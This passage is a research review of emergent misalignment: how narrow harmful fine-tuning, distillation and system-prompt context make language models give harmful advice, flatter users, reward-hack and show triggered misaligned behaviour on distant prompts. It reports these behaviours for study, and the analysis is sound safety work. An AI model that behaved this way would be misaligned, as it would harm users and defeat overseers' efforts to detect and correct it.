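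*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* provides some independent support. Its researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with many different learning-rate schedules, hoping that some would lead to a narrower solution. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had learned the advice better than the other but stayed more harmless elsewhere. The largest advantage in harmlessness was about 2 points out of 100 on 320 questions designed to test harmfulness, and 4 points on 200 everyday questions. The search covered only one model and one training set, but nothing in it suggests that a narrow solution is easy to find by chance.

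Soligo and colleagues caution that their measures lack a strong theoretical grounding and that they have not tested the measures as predictors. A developer choosing test questions also cannot use their explanation to identify which remote questions will draw harmful answers.

### Harm plotted against distance

Li and colleagues address that question with a much larger set of test prompts. They fine-tuned six open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters: four from Alibaba's Qwen family, Google's Gemma 3 and the Allen Institute's Olmo 3.1. The four training datasets contained insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations for extreme sports. They tested 12 of the 24 possible pairings of model and dataset, using four models each for code and medicine and two each for finance and sports.

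The test prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of different chatbots. Many of these prompts give a model little opportunity to answer harmfully, so Li and colleagues filtered a random sample of 2,000. They told a small Qwen model to be evil, had it answer every prompt in the sample, and used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to score the answers from 0 to 100 for harm. They kept the 822 prompts whose answers scored above 50. Before fine-tuning a model, they measured each prompt's activation distance in that model from the centroid of the training prompts. GPT-5.4 then scored the fine-tuned model's answers.

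Harm fell with distance in all 12 settings, with an average rank correlation of -0.73. Before fine-tuning, the average was -0.07. A lack of harm does not fully explain that weak correlation, because the original models' scores still varied by more than 20 points. The pattern also appeared without the filter, with an average correlation of -0.745 for four models trained on insecure code and tested on the full 2,000 prompts. Li and colleagues also found negative correlations in three other settings with OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, although the correlation was weaker in the one where fine-tuning produced little harm.

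This is good evidence of order, and it covers more models and prompts than the studies of facts and opinions do. But the 12 settings are not independent tests, because all use the same prompts, eight use Qwen models, and the three kinds of bad advice lie close together in activation space.

The evidence on how harm declines with distance is much weaker. Li and colleagues did not fit a curve, so they did not test whether the decline is steady, happens in a step, or levels off. In the one model for which they map the training sets against the test prompts, the advice data are also generally far from the chat prompts. If harm drops sharply just outside the training topic, most of that drop would lie in a region with few test prompts. Adding a graded series of prompts, from medical questions through nutrition and fitness to everyday chat, could show whether it does.

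The distances also have no common scale across models. In Gemma 3 trained on insecure code, the cosine similarity between a test prompt and the centroid was always between 0.95 and 0.99, so the entire gradient for that model falls between distances of 0.01 and 0.05. A developer could not use a distance that proved safe in one model as the cut-off in another.

### What the correlation means for one prompt

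As noted earlier, Li and colleagues calculated their correlations on averages of up to 20 prompts at the layer that gave the strongest result. Averaging matters more here than the choice of layer. Suppose harm depends on distance along a straight line, plus independent noise for each prompt. If the correlation for single prompts is r, then the correlation R for averages of n neighbouring prompts is approximately

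$$R=\frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2+(1-r^2)/n}}$$

Averaging the prompts in each group preserves the trend but divides the variance of the noise by the number of prompts. With 20 prompts per group, a single-prompt correlation of only -0.22 would produce the reported Pearson correlation of about -0.72. Distance would then account for about 5% of the variation in harm between single prompts. The true share could be higher, because the calculation treats all deviation of the group averages from a straight line as noise, and some of it may come from a curved relation. Still, the reported correlation is compatible with distance being a fairly poor predictor of harm for any one prompt.

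A measure that works on average would still help a developer decide which thousand prompts to test first, but a correlation between group averages is not enough to show that a particular question far from the training data is safe.

Some of the noise comes from the scoring. Li and colleagues scored 200 answers by hand, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with GPT-5.4's. Scores from two other companies' models agreed with GPT-5.4's about equally well on 1,000 answers. Li and colleagues therefore consider GPT-5.4 a reliable judge, but a correlation of 0.60 leaves a lot of disagreement about individual answers. Random disagreement would make a gradient harder to detect rather than create one, and it mostly cancels out in the averages. A bias that varied with distance would be more serious, for example if GPT-5.4 scored advice as harmful more readily than fiction. Comparing human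 and model scores separately for near and remote prompts would show whether the judge has such a bias.

A single harm score can also combine several different gradients. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They excluded test items from the same subject area as the training data. They expressed each change as a share of the largest increase possible:

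$$\Delta_b=\frac{r_b(\text{after})-r_b(\text{before})}{1-r_b(\text{before})}$$

Here r_b is the rate of behaviour b. If the rate of deception rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the change is 0.4. Many pairs of fine-tuned models had identical misalignment rates on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, but 68% of those pairs differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code gave a rate of zero on the eight questions but a change of 0.18 in discrimination. The overall score could therefore show a moderate decline with distance when harmful advice declines steeply and deception stays level.

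Domingues and colleagues also found that some models barely changed, which left almost nothing for distance to predict. The average change ranged from 0.565 in Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B. They suspect that the adapters they trained could not influence much of Qwen's unusual architecture, so its small change may not be a sign of robust values. Whatever the cause, distance measured on the original model could not have predicted this difference between the two models.

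### Other reasons for the pattern

Prompts differ in how much freedom they give the model. A request for advice leaves much more room for harm than a request to translate a sentence. If open-ended prompts happen to be closer to the training data, harm will decrease as distance increases, even if distance itself has no effect.

Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how open-ended each of the 822 prompts was. More open-ended prompts tended to be closer to the three training sets made up of requests for advice or recommendations. There was no strong tendency of this kind for the fourth set, insecure code, but harm still declined with distance after training on it. Openness therefore cannot explain the decline in the four code settings. It could explain part of the decline in the other eight, and comparing only prompts with similar openness ratings would show how much.

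Language models may also be prone to answer some questions badly once their safety training weakens. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* compared fine-tuned models with the pretrained model, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Their harmlessness scores had an average correlation of about 0.30 across questions, so fine-tuning may partly bring back the pretrained model's habits. Li and colleagues' control does not address this possibility, because it uses the assistant model, in which those habits would be suppressed. Calculating the same distances and harm scores for the pretrained model would show whether it already gave more harmful answers to prompts near the training data.

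Another useful control would be a model fine-tuned on good answers to the same prompts. Domingues and colleagues found almost no rise in misalignment in models trained this way, which suggests that the harmful answers cause most of it. However, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* found some broad misalignment even after training on the most upvoted chemistry answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. The most downvoted answers to the same questions had a larger effect. Subtracting the results for good answers from those for bad ones at each distance would isolate the effect of harmful content and show how it changes with distance.

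Surface properties of the training data matter as well as its meaning. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training text, and that standardising these while preserving the meaning changed how easily models could become misaligned again after realignment. Li and colleagues found that rewriting their training data in another format greatly weakened the effect. Activation distance reflects both surface properties and meaning, so its success may be partly due to the surface properties.

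### Models told to be evil

One popular explanation of emergent misalignment is that the model has adopted an evil persona. If fine-tuning only switched on such a persona, a model instructed to be evil should show a similar pattern. Li and colleagues tested this with four models and the unfiltered set of 2,000 prompts. They compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with models given either an evil system prompt or a prompt containing harmful answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions. The table gives the rank correlation between harm and distance from the insecure-code centroid.

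| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Evil system prompt | Eight harmful examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | -0.86 | -0.08 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | -0.64 | -0.28 | -0.01 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | -0.65 | -0.66 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 3 27B | -0.84 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Average correlation | -0.75 | -0.08 | 0.43 |
| Average harm score (0 to 100) | 27.7 | 49.9 | 17.5 |

Only fine-tuning gave a clear negative correlation in every model. Li and colleagues conclude that a general evil persona does not capture emergent misalignment. But the average correlation of -0.08 for the system prompt is misleading, because it combines a strong decline in Olmo with a strong rise in Gemma. Telling Olmo to be evil produced the same correlation as fine-tuning it, so for that model we cannot tell from the correlation alone whether it learned from insecure code or adopted a persona.

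The results for the eight examples are also hard to interpret, because distance was measured from the code centroid and these examples are answers to general questions, not code. If their influence also declines with distance, it should be strongest on prompts similar to the eight questions, which may be far from the code centroid. That would explain the positive correlations in three of the four models. Measuring distance from the eight examples would test this.

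The comparison is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning activates an evil persona equally for every prompt. It is weaker evidence against a persona that fine-tuning makes more likely in some contexts than in others. A system prompt is present at full strength whatever the user asks, but a learned persona might appear mainly when a prompt resembles the training data, which would be compatible with a gradient over distance from that data.

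### When only the wording changes

As mentioned earlier, distance hardly predicted which paraphrases of a question, or which random tokens added to its end, would draw harmful answers, even though the harmfulness of the answers varied widely. Li and colleagues collected 30 answers to each version with added tokens. The spread in average harm score among versions of the same question was between 52 and 74 points, depending on the model, though some of that must be chance.

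A distance gives the same weight to movement in every direction. Rewording a question may move its activations a long way in directions that make no difference to harm, and a little in a direction that does. Li and colleagues therefore looked for a direction v that predicts harm, using the 822 chat prompts:

$$v=\arg\min_w\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i-(x_i-c)\cdot w\bigr)^2+\alpha\lVert w\rVert^2$$

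Here, x_i is the activation vector of prompt i before fine-tuning, c is the centroid of the training data, and y_i is the harm score of the fine-tuned model's answer. The last term penalizes large values of w, which would fit noise in the data. Once v is known, the predicted harm for a new prompt x is (x − c) · v.

The researchers fitted v on the chat prompts and tested it on the reworded questions. Across three combinations of model and training data, its predictions had rank correlations with harm of 0.53 to 0.75 for the appended tokens and 0.33 to 0.42 for the paraphrases. So the original model's activations contain information about which wordings will lead to harmful answers, but reducing them to a distance discards it.

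Fitting v requires harm scores from a model that has already been fine-tuned. The fitted direction could help a developer choose further tests for that model, but it cannot forecast the effect of future training. The formula also predicts zero harm for a prompt exactly at the centroid, where the distance account predicts the most. The direction may describe the chat prompts well, but it cannot correctly describe how harm changes over the full range of distances from the training data.

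### Overlap instead of distance

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* replaces distance from a single point with overlap between the training prompts and the test prompt. Its researchers took the training prompts' activations before fine-tuning and found the k directions along which they varied most, v₁ to v_k. They then calculated how much of a test prompt's activation vector lies in the space formed by those directions:

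$$q(a)=\frac{\bigl\lVert\sum_{j=1}^{k}\bigl((a-c)\cdot v_j\bigr)v_j\bigr\rVert}{\lVert a-c\rVert}$$

Overlap measures how closely a test prompt's difference from the training average follows the directions in which the training prompts vary, regardless of how large that difference is. Suppose the training prompts vary only along (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). A test prompt that differs from their average by (3, 0, 4) has an overlap of 3/5, or 0.6. One that differs by (30, 0, 0) is six times as far away but has an overlap of 1.

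The researchers expected fine-tuning to shift the activations of high-overlap test prompts much as it shifted those of the training prompts. They tested this on three combinations of 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, training data and test questions. They measured how well the main directions of the training prompts' shifts could reproduce each test prompt's shift. With 128 directions and activations from the last token, a curve based on overlap explained 84% of the variation in this measure at layer 32, in the middle of the model, but only 26% at the last layer. When the researchers averaged activations over all the tokens of a prompt, the figures were 25% and 18% respectively.

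Overlap with random directions explained less than 10% in each case. This is a fairly weak comparison, because activations for almost any text may vary along some of the same directions, and random directions would mostly miss these. The main directions from an unrelated set of prompts would be a better control. If overlap with those directions predicted the shifts equally well, the result would reflect something general about the model rather than a relation between these training and test prompts.

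This test also measures shifts in activations rather than harm. Two prompts with similar shifts can still get answers that differ in how harmful they are. To predict harm itself, the study used only the test prompts' activations. It measured them along 150 random directions and fitted a model to predict harmlessness after fine-tuning. On prompts left out of the fitting, the predictions explained between 22% and 52% of the variation in harmlessness.

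That is well above the rough 5% estimated for distance, and it applies to single prompts. The comparison is unfair because the predictor could use up to 150 measurements and needed harmlessness scores from the fine-tuned model, whereas distance is one number that needs no scores. Still, the result shows how much a prompt's own features can predict. Those features cannot be the whole explanation, because models fine-tuned from the same original on different data did not misbehave on exactly the same questions.

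## Topic, task, format and context as separate distances

Activation distance combines topic, format and openness, so researchers have to vary one while holding the others fixed to find out which affects transfer.

### Topic against task

*Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) combines each of three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with each of four tasks (advising, tutoring, critiquing a text and summarising a text). For example, "Can I just stop taking my antidepressant?" asks for advice, while a request to explain how antidepressants work asks for tutoring. Each of the 12 combinations has 4,100 training examples with harmful answers and 400 test prompts. The researchers fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on one combination at a time and tested each fine-tuned model on all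 12.

In all three models, harm fell slightly when the topic changed and more sharply when the task changed. A judge model scored the answers, and its scores matched a human's on 88 to 96% of a sample, depending on the task.

Askin and colleagues also used distillation, in which a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to each possible next token. They fine-tuned each teacher on harmful answers from one combination. They then trained its student on answers to 240 prompts on many topics, using only answers that had passed a filter for harm. The students still picked up much of their teachers' harmfulness, an effect called subliminal learning. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers from four students based on Qwen3-14B.

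| Teacher's harmful training | Medical tutoring | Medical advice | Finance tutoring | Sports summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | 65.2 | 74.8 | 45.2 | 25.8 |
| Finance tutoring | 53.0 | 56.8 | 61.3 | 42.0 |
| Medical advice | 44.2 | 87.5 | 28.0 | 4.5 |
| Sports summaries | 8.5 | 22.2 | 10.5 | 24.5 |

The first column supports the main finding. On medical tutoring, changing the topic of the teacher's training to finance reduces harm by 12 points, and changing its task to advice reduces it by 21. But the first row shows the opposite pattern. The student of the medical tutoring teacher gives 20 points less harm when the test topic changes to finance, and nearly 10 points more when the test task changes to advice. Requests for advice seem to produce harmful answers whatever the teacher learned. Among the 240 broad prompts, those that left more room for a harmful answer also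 generally produced more harmful answers.

The columns avoid that problem by comparing students on the same prompts, but they can be skewed by training tasks that make a model more harmful everywhere. Among the Olmo teachers, the average rate over all 12 combinations ranged from 24.2% to 62.7% depending on the training task, but only from 45.5% to 47.9% depending on the training topic. This large effect of task is unrelated to how close the training is to the test. In the table, the finance tutoring teacher produced more harm on sports summaries than the teacher trained on them.

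We can remove both effects by subtracting each row's and column's average and adding back the overall average. Cells that share only the task are then about 2.5 points below what we would expect, cells that share only the topic are about 2 points above, and cells that share neither are about 9 points below. Sixteen numbers from distilled models are too little evidence to overturn a pattern found in full grids for three directly fine-tuned models. But part of the advantage of task may come from some tasks spreading or attracting more harm in general, and applying the same correction to the full grids would show how much.

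The distilled students also expose a limit of every distance computed from training text. In one comparison, two students trained on the same prompts and the same answers, and only their teachers differed. The student of the medical tutoring teacher gave misaligned answers to 61.5% of medical tutoring prompts, and the student of the sports summary teacher to 8.5%. Any measure based on the text would have predicted the same result for both. (Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't have this problem to the same degree, because the model learns only from the text.)

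### An artificial language with graded tasks

Natural topics and tasks have no obvious scale of similarity, so Askin and colleagues built an artificial language in which they could set it themselves. A small model reads a sequence of items, each written as a few tokens, and answers with one or more of them. The topic determines which 16 items can occur and how likely each is to follow another. The task is a rule for choosing the answer, such as "give the last item". Each task also has an alternative rule, such as "give the first item", which stands in for misaligned behaviour.

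The researchers trained the model from scratch, taught it to use the standard rules everywhere, and then switched one combination of topic and task to its alternative rule. In one experiment, use of the alternative rose by 84 to 93 percentage points on the trained task in all five topics, including one that shared almost nothing with the training topic. On the other five tasks, the rise ranged from about zero to 78 points.

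A larger version of the language grades both kinds of similarity. Its graded tasks each sort the items into two sets and ask for the first item from one of them. If A and B are the sets that two tasks use for the standard answer, their similarity is the number of items in both divided by the number in either:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

With 32 items in each set and 28 in common, the similarity is 28/36, or 0.78. The other two tasks have similarities of 0.60 and 0.33 to the trained one. Transfer rose with both topic and task similarity, and task similarity had the stronger effect.

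This is the best-controlled evidence for the finding, but the experiment's design makes that finding more likely. Every prompt opens with a label that identifies the task, and nothing labels the topic. A model that learned to use the alternative rule whenever it saw the label would apply it to every topic and to no other task. Each graded task has its own label, so the drop from the trained task to its nearest neighbour reflects both the change of label and the lower overlap between the tasks. Only the further drops, from 0.78 downwards, isolate the effect of similarity.

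The ungraded tasks show how easy it is to misjudge which tasks are similar. After training on "first item instead of last", the alternative rule became 37 points more common on that task and 41 points more common on a task about the most and least frequent items. On a task about the majority item, it rose by 5 points at most. The researchers call the majority task structurally distinct, but its correct answer is the last item, or the first under the alternative rule, whenever no item fills more than half the sequence. Because no item can follow itself, none can fill more than half of a sequence of four or six items, and these make up about half of all sequences. The majority task therefore requires the same answers as the trained task at least half the time, yet there was almost no transfer between them.

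Earlier training mattered too. For the hardest task, the alternative rule's average rate across the other 95 combinations rose from about 7% to 15% as the rule's share of the pretraining answers rose from 32.5% to 100%. For the easiest task, the rate stayed between 15% and 18%. The researchers did not subtract the rates from before the final training, so some of the rise may predate it.

When Askin and colleagues retrained their harmful natural-language models on good answers from one combination, harm on the 240 broad prompts usually fell to a low level, regardless of how that combination was related to the original harmful data. Harming the models had followed a different pattern, so developers may learn little about removing a behaviour from the gradient for acquiring it.

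### The same content in another format

Tasks in the natural-language grid also differ in prompt format. For example, a request for a summary contains a quoted passage, and a request for a critique may contain a forum thread. Some of the effect of task could therefore come from format.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of format by rewriting three sets of training data while trying to preserve their content. Besides the medical advice already mentioned, they rewrote unpopular aesthetic preferences as code and insecure code as advice. In one example, the question "What kind of music do you like?" became an exercise to write a function that returns the assistant's favourite music, and the answer was still out-of-tune recorder solos.

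The rate of misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions fell in every model and dataset, by 52.5% on average (presumably a relative decrease, although the paper doesn't specify). A distance account predicts this fall for medical advice and aesthetic preferences, because the eight questions are in ordinary language and the rewriting moved the training data away from them.

Turning the insecure code data into advice should have moved it closer to the test questions and made the model more harmful, but the model became less harmful here too. Rewriting may weaken training data whatever the new format, perhaps because the result is less natural. Rewriting the examples without changing their format would test this. The content may also have changed more than intended. In the original data the assistant inserts flaws without comment, whereas in a rewritten example it openly recommends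 a loose security check and dismisses the stricter one as fussy. Betley and colleagues' control experiments suggest that such differences in apparent intent matter a great deal.

### One direction of misalignment or several

Different harmful training sets can change a model's parameters in similar ways, as noted earlier. Soligo, Turner and colleagues made a similar claim about activations in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They extracted a direction from differences between a misaligned model's average activations, and could make the model more or less harmful by adding or removing it. Directions from models trained on different datasets had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

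Li and colleagues repeated the extraction with a wider range of training data. The table compares directions in Qwen2.5-32B with the direction from bad medical advice, averaged over layers.

| Other training set | Same topic | Same format | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic preferences, as chat | No | Yes | 0.80 |
| Medical advice, as code | Yes | No | 0.46 |
| Aesthetic preferences, as code | No | No | -0.12 |

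Format made the larger difference here, but topic also mattered, since the two medical directions were still fairly similar. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the medical-advice and financial-advice directions had a similarity of 0.77. The insecure-code direction had a similarity of -0.04 with the medical direction and 0.18 with the financial one.

Measurement noise could explain part of the gap between 0.80 and 0.46. A model that seldom gives harmful answers provides less evidence for estimating a direction, and the reformatted data did produce less harm. Random error in either estimate pulls the similarity towards zero. Noise alone would not produce the negative values that the last pair in the table had at every layer. Extracting each direction twice, from separate halves of the answers, would show how high the similarity could have been.

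Li and colleagues also removed directions from the Olmo model trained on medical advice. Removing the model's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. The two directions are almost at right angles on average, so the second removal should have had little effect. Perhaps the code direction includes something that was suppressing harmful answers in the medical model, or perhaps removing any prominent direction damages the model's safeguards. Removing a few unrelated directions would distinguish these explanations.

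The two sets of results are compatible if the shared direction belongs to a cluster of similar training sets. The medical, financial and sports data lie close together in activation space, so agreement among them does not show that all harmful training has the same effect. A direction that can cause misalignment is also easier to find than one that accounts for it. In the artificial language of Askin and colleagues, adding one direction at five times its natural strength cut the share of standard answers from 96% to 23% across all tasks and topics. Subtracting it from the misaligned model at three times that strength only cut the share of alternative answers from 42% to 32%.

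### The context in which training happens

A behaviour can also spread from one context to another while the topic, task and format stay the same. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B on four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning concisely, agreeing with users' wrong answers, and reward hacking, which here means writing code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones. They trained a separate copy of each model for each behaviour under each of 15 system prompts, 120 copies in all, and also tested every copy under other prompts.

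Narrowness is the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under the other prompts. A model that mentions goblins in 60% of answers under the training prompt and 10% elsewhere has a narrowness of 50 percentage points. The Persona Hierarchy Model is the hypothesis that the ordinary assistant persona a model presents without a system prompt also influences its behaviour under every other prompt. If so, training in a context close to that default would change the shared persona and the behaviour would spread widely, while training in an unusual context would mostly change behaviour in that context.

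Transfer was narrower when the activations under the training prompt were farther from those under the default. The correlation between distance and narrowness, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama, and the rank correlations were 0.60 and 0.47. In the paper's abstract, narrowness is described as rising with similarity to the default, but in the results it rises with distance, as the hypothesis requires. Zhao and colleagues claim only that distance ranks training contexts by how narrowly they transfer, and the strength of the relation varies between behaviours.

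This distance is measured from the training context to the default, not to the test context. The distance between training and test contexts could still explain the correlation. If the default is near the middle of the prompts, a prompt far from the default is also far from most of the others, and that alone would make transfer from it narrow. Plotting transfer for each pair of training and test prompts against the distance between them would help separate the two explanations.

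Existing results suggest that the default of no system prompt has a special role. A model trained without a system prompt to mention goblins did so in 40.2% of answers under three system prompts. Models trained under those three prompts mentioned goblins in 63.8% of answers under their training prompts, but in 0.4% under other prompts. A symmetric distance cannot explain this difference. For reward hacking, the contrast was smaller in relative terms, at 74.2% against 27.0%.

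Some training prompts also ask for the behaviour being trained, such as one telling the model to keep its reasoning short. Training under such a prompt may transfer little to other prompts because the prompt already explains the behaviour. Recomputing the correlation without these prompts would show how much they contribute to it.

### Moving a context towards the default

Zhao and colleagues also changed the distance by training a model on 8,000 ordinary web texts to respond under a playful system prompt as it would by default. They then taught it each behaviour under the playful prompt. For comparison, they instead trained the model to respond alike under the playful prompt and another persona, or under two unrelated personas.

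| First stage of training | Distance from default | Narrowness, goblins | Narrowness, agreeing with errors | Narrowness, reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Playful aligned with default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | -0.1 |
| Playful aligned with a competitive persona | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| Playful aligned with an amnesiac persona | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
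| Two unrelated personas aligned | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Aligning the playful prompt with the default broadened later transfer for all three behaviours, and the same held for two other training prompts. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers chose which contexts to move. But aligning two unrelated personas barely changed the playful prompt's distance from the default and still lowered narrowness by 9 points for agreeing with errors, so some of the reduction for that behaviour came from the extra training itself. Goblin mentions remained mostly confined to the playful prompt even after it was almost indistinguishable from the default on this measure, so the model could evidently still tell the two contexts apart.

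Earlier training under the default prompt had a similar effect. After a first round of goblin training with no system prompt, goblins appeared in 46.4% of answers outside the prompts used for the second round. The second round raised the rate to 68.0%, whereas the second round alone had left it at 0.4%.

### What all the prompts share

Broad transfer may occur partly because a chat model's input always contains some of the same tokens. A short header after the user's message marks the start of the assistant's turn, and it is identical whatever the system prompt says. Zhao and colleagues replaced a fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's at either the system prompt or this header, to see which replacement removed the new behaviour. They adapted the method from *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization*, an earlier paper on emergent misalignment by several of the same researchers.

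Models with narrow transfer depended more on the system prompt, while models with broad transfer depended more on the header. In a model trained to reward-hack under "You are a helpful assistant", replacing the header's activations at one middle layer lowered the rate of reward hacking from 72% to 46%. If training attaches a behaviour to tokens that every conversation contains, two prompts on unrelated topics can share its trigger.

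Training a model in an unusual context does not always prevent the trained behavior from appearing outside it. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama on risky financial advice under a system prompt that gave only a session number. The model's answers to general questions were misaligned 57.1% of the time with that prompt and 48.8% without it. When the prompt instead described the assistant as a homunculus, an artificial being from alchemy, the rates were 67.0% with the prompt and 27.7% without it.

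Adding a penalty for changes in the model's responses under the default prompt made both triggers far more specific. The rate without the trigger fell to 3.3% for the session number and 2.4% for the homunculus, while the rate with it stayed above 60%. Although the penalty applied only to the default prompt, it also limited transfer to generic and persona prompts, as one would expect if the model uses many of the same internal mechanisms for all of these prompts.

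## What best predicts transfer between domains and between traits

One way to forecast how far a behaviour will spread from one domain to another is to measure only how strongly the model learned it, ignoring the distance between the domains. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this method by fine-tuning five open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on unsafe advice about either medicine or extreme sports. They then measured how often the models gave unsafe advice in both of these domains and on cooking, cybersecurity, home repairs and social life. They also trained other copies to be sycophantic about legal or medical questions, and tested these on both domains and on finance, security and sport.

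The learning rates ranged from 0.00000001 to 0.01, so some copies learned almost nothing, while others gave unsafe advice on nearly every question in the training domain.

### A straight line between two rates

Percentages are awkward to compare over such a wide range because they cannot go below 0 or above 100. A model whose unsafe rate rises from 50% to 60% has lost a fifth of its safe answers, but one that goes from 89% to 99% has lost ten-elevenths of them. The probit transform accounts for this by stretching both ends of the scale. It converts a rate into the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 98% about 2.

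Mukherjee and colleagues transformed both rates and fitted a straight line for each pair of domains:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}})=\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

Here Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform, p_in and p_out are the in-domain and out-of-domain rates, α is the intercept and β is the slope. The table uses two slopes they found for transfer from medical advice to home repairs, 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers of each model and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. The intercept of -0.5 is invented.

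| In-domain rate (%) | Out-of-domain rate with slope 0.63 (%) | Out-of-domain rate with slope 0.37 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 13 | 19 |
| 50 | 31 | 31 |
| 84 | 55 | 45 |
| 98 | 79 | 60 |

An in-domain rate of 84% becomes 0.99 after the transform. The steeper line gives -0.5 + 0.63 × 0.99 = 0.13, which converts back to 55%, and the shallower one gives -0.13, or 45%. At an in-domain rate of 50%, both lines predict the same transfer, and below that the shallower line predicts more. So when the intercepts are equal, a shallow slope limits spillover only if the model has learned the behaviour fairly well.

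The transformed rates can fall on a straight line even if the distance between domains has no effect. Suppose a model answers a question unsafely when its inclination to do so exceeds that question's threshold. If the thresholds in each domain follow a bell curve, and training raises a single inclination that all domains share, the transformed rates lie exactly on a line. Its slope is the spread of the thresholds in the training domain divided by their spread in the test domain, and its intercept depends on which domain has the lower thresholds.

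This simple account fails in at least one case. Swapping the training and test domains should give the reciprocal of the slope, so the two slopes should multiply to 1. In OLMo 3 7B, the slope was 0.82 from medicine to sports and 0.16 from sports to medicine, which multiply to only 0.13. Training must therefore have raised the inclination more in the training domain than in the other domain. If the other domain gets the same fraction of the increase in both directions, that fraction is the square root of 0.13, or 0.36.

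OLMo is an outlier here, as the other four models had slopes of 0.39 to 0.66 from sports to medicine. But the calculation may still be a useful way to measure closeness between domains, because differences between the domains' thresholds cancel out. Researchers could compare this measure with activation distance if they trained models on more than two domains.

Mukherjee and colleagues do not relate their slopes or intercepts to the similarity between domains, so their results do not show whether nearer domains have higher transfer at the same in-domain rate. They could test this with their ten pairs of domains for unsafe advice by calculating each pair's predicted transfer at a fixed in-domain rate, say 84%, and correlating it with the distance between the domains.

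### How well the line predicts a new model

When Mukherjee and colleagues trained all the layers, a single line for each pair of domains closely fitted the results from all five models. But the wide range of learning rates makes a close fit easier. If the rates in both domains start near zero and rise as the model learns more, they will correlate strongly even if the domains are rather different.

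For models left out of the fit, the median R² (the share of variation explained) was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both. With errors of this size, a developer can predict that a model that gives unsafe answers to 90% of medical questions will probably also give many unsafe answers about home repairs, but can't certify a model as safe.

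In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, R² was negative, meaning the predictions were less accurate than the left-out model's own average. The lowest value was -6.81, for OLMo trained on sports and tested on cooking. The error there was only 14 points, but OLMo's rates on cooking varied so little that this was large by comparison.

The rates depend heavily on the definition of unsafe. Of 547,156 answers about medicine and home repairs, 25.4% counted as unsafe under the researchers' own scoring instructions, but only 4.3% counted as misaligned under those that Betley and colleagues had used for emergent misalignment. The slope from medicine to home repairs changed much less, ranging from 0.56 to 0.70 across scoring methods. The relation between the two domains therefore seems more robust than either rate, but much of the measured behaviour is bad advice too mild to count as emergent misalignment.

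### Sycophancy spreads almost fully

For sycophancy, the two rates were nearly equal. A model that flattered users' mistaken beliefs in 80% of legal questions would do so in roughly 80% of questions about finance, security, medicine and sport. There was no decline that semantic distance could explain. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sycophancy generalises more easily than unsafe advice.

The form of the questions could also explain the full transfer of sycophancy. In the example of legal training data, a user called Jason states a false belief about how to answer a competitor's letter. In the medical example, a user called David states a false belief about insulin. If the questions in the other domains have the same form, only the topic changes, and the model can learn to agree whenever a user introduces himself and says what he believes. The unsafe data had less in common, since the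 medical and sports sets came from an earlier study and a language model wrote the test questions for the other four domains. Testing the sycophantic models on longer requests, with the user's mistaken belief in the middle, would show whether the full transfer depends on the form of the questions.

### Which layers learn

Common ways of limiting what a model learns had little effect on the slope. In Qwen2.5-14B trained on medical advice, changing the LoRA adapter size or the weight decay changed the slope by at most 0.13 for any test domain. But training only the last three layers instead of the whole model reduced the slope by a median of 0.28. For unsafe advice, training the last three layers gave a shallower slope than training the first three in all ten pairs of domains, and in 48 of the 50 combinations of model and pair. Sycophancy rates stayed nearly equal whichever layers were trained.

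A lower slope could still go with a higher intercept, so Mukherjee and colleagues also compared actual rates. They paired runs that trained the first three layers with runs that trained the last three, where both had the same settings apart from the learning rate and in-domain rates within two points. Training the last layers instead of the first lowered the out-of-domain rate by a median of only 2 points across all 1,450 comparisons, but by 28 points across the 376 comparisons where both in-domain rates were at least 50%. This matches the invented example, where the lines separate only at higher rates. About three-quarters of the matched runs used Qwen2.5-14B, so there is less evidence that other models behave this way.

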